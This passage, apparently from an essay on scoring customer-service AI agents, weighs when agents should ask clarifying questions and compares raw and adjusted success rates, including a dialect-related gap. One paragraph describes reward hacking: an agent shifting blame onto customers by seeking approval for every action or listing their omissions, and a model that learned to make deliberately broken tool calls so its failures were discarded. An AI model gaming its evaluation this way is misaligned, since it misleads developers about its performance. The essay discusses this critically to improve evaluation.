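When a task fails because the customer left something out, the important question for training is whether the agent should have asked about it, since handling vague requests is a large part of customer service. There is some case for blaming the customer, because an agent can't know what somebody left out, and one that asks about everything is tiresome to use.

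Suppose a customer with two orders writes "cancel my order". Cancelling the right one is worth 10, cancelling the wrong one is worth −20, and asking which one they mean subtracts 1. If the two orders are equally likely, guessing is worth −5 on average and asking is worth 9, so an agent that guesses deserves a low rating, however vague the customer was. Guessing is the better choice only if the agent is right more than 29 times in 30. If 99% of customers who write this mean the newer order, choosing that order is worth 9.7 on average, and the agent should go ahead without asking. It will occasionally cancel the wrong order, but those failures shouldn't count against its decision.

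The label "user error" would fit a wrong guess in either case. It doesn't tell the developer whether to penalize the agent.

### One score or two

The raw success rate measures how often customers got what they needed. An adjusted rate is useful because it is meant to measure how well the agent did its part, but publishing it alone can hide failures that a better agent would prevent. Seshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, and in 39.4% of those with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. If labellers blamed the extra failures on how customers had worded their requests, most of this gap could disappear from the adjusted rate, even though the agent would still be serving the second group worse.

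The adjustment also doesn't make different tests comparable. Kantharuban and Mueller ran the same GPT-5.2 agent with many kinds of simulated customer, and its adjusted success rate ranged from 30% to 85%. A difficult customer can lead an agent to make its own mistakes, which the adjustment doesn't remove from the score. Like risk adjustment in surgery, it corrects only for difficulties that somebody has recorded properly.

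An adjusted score could also reward excuses. If the GPT-5.2 agent got a quarter of its own failures relabelled as the customers', its adjusted success would rise from 75% to 80% without it helping any more customers. It might do this by asking customers to confirm every action, so that they had approved each mistake, or by listing in its reports everything they forgot to mention. Composer's deliberately broken tool calls show that a model can learn to get its failures discarded. None of the studies here trained an agent on adjusted scores, so it is unknown whether agents would learn to make such excuses.

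Developers should publish both scores and the number of failures they attribute to each cause. They should be more careful about training on the adjusted score. At a minimum, the labels should be based on records the agent can't edit, and a customer's approval shouldn't automatically excuse the agent. The label in the earbuds example follows the second rule, since the agent was blamed for a choice the customer had approved.

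When the cause of a failure is uncertain, a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single adjusted score. On Seshadri and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o's success rate of 45% would rise to about 77% if only the failures it caused alone counted against it, and to about 70% if those it shared with the customer counted too. The 75% for GPT-5.2, a much newer model, falls inside that range, so adjusted scores from different labellers are a poor way to compare agents.
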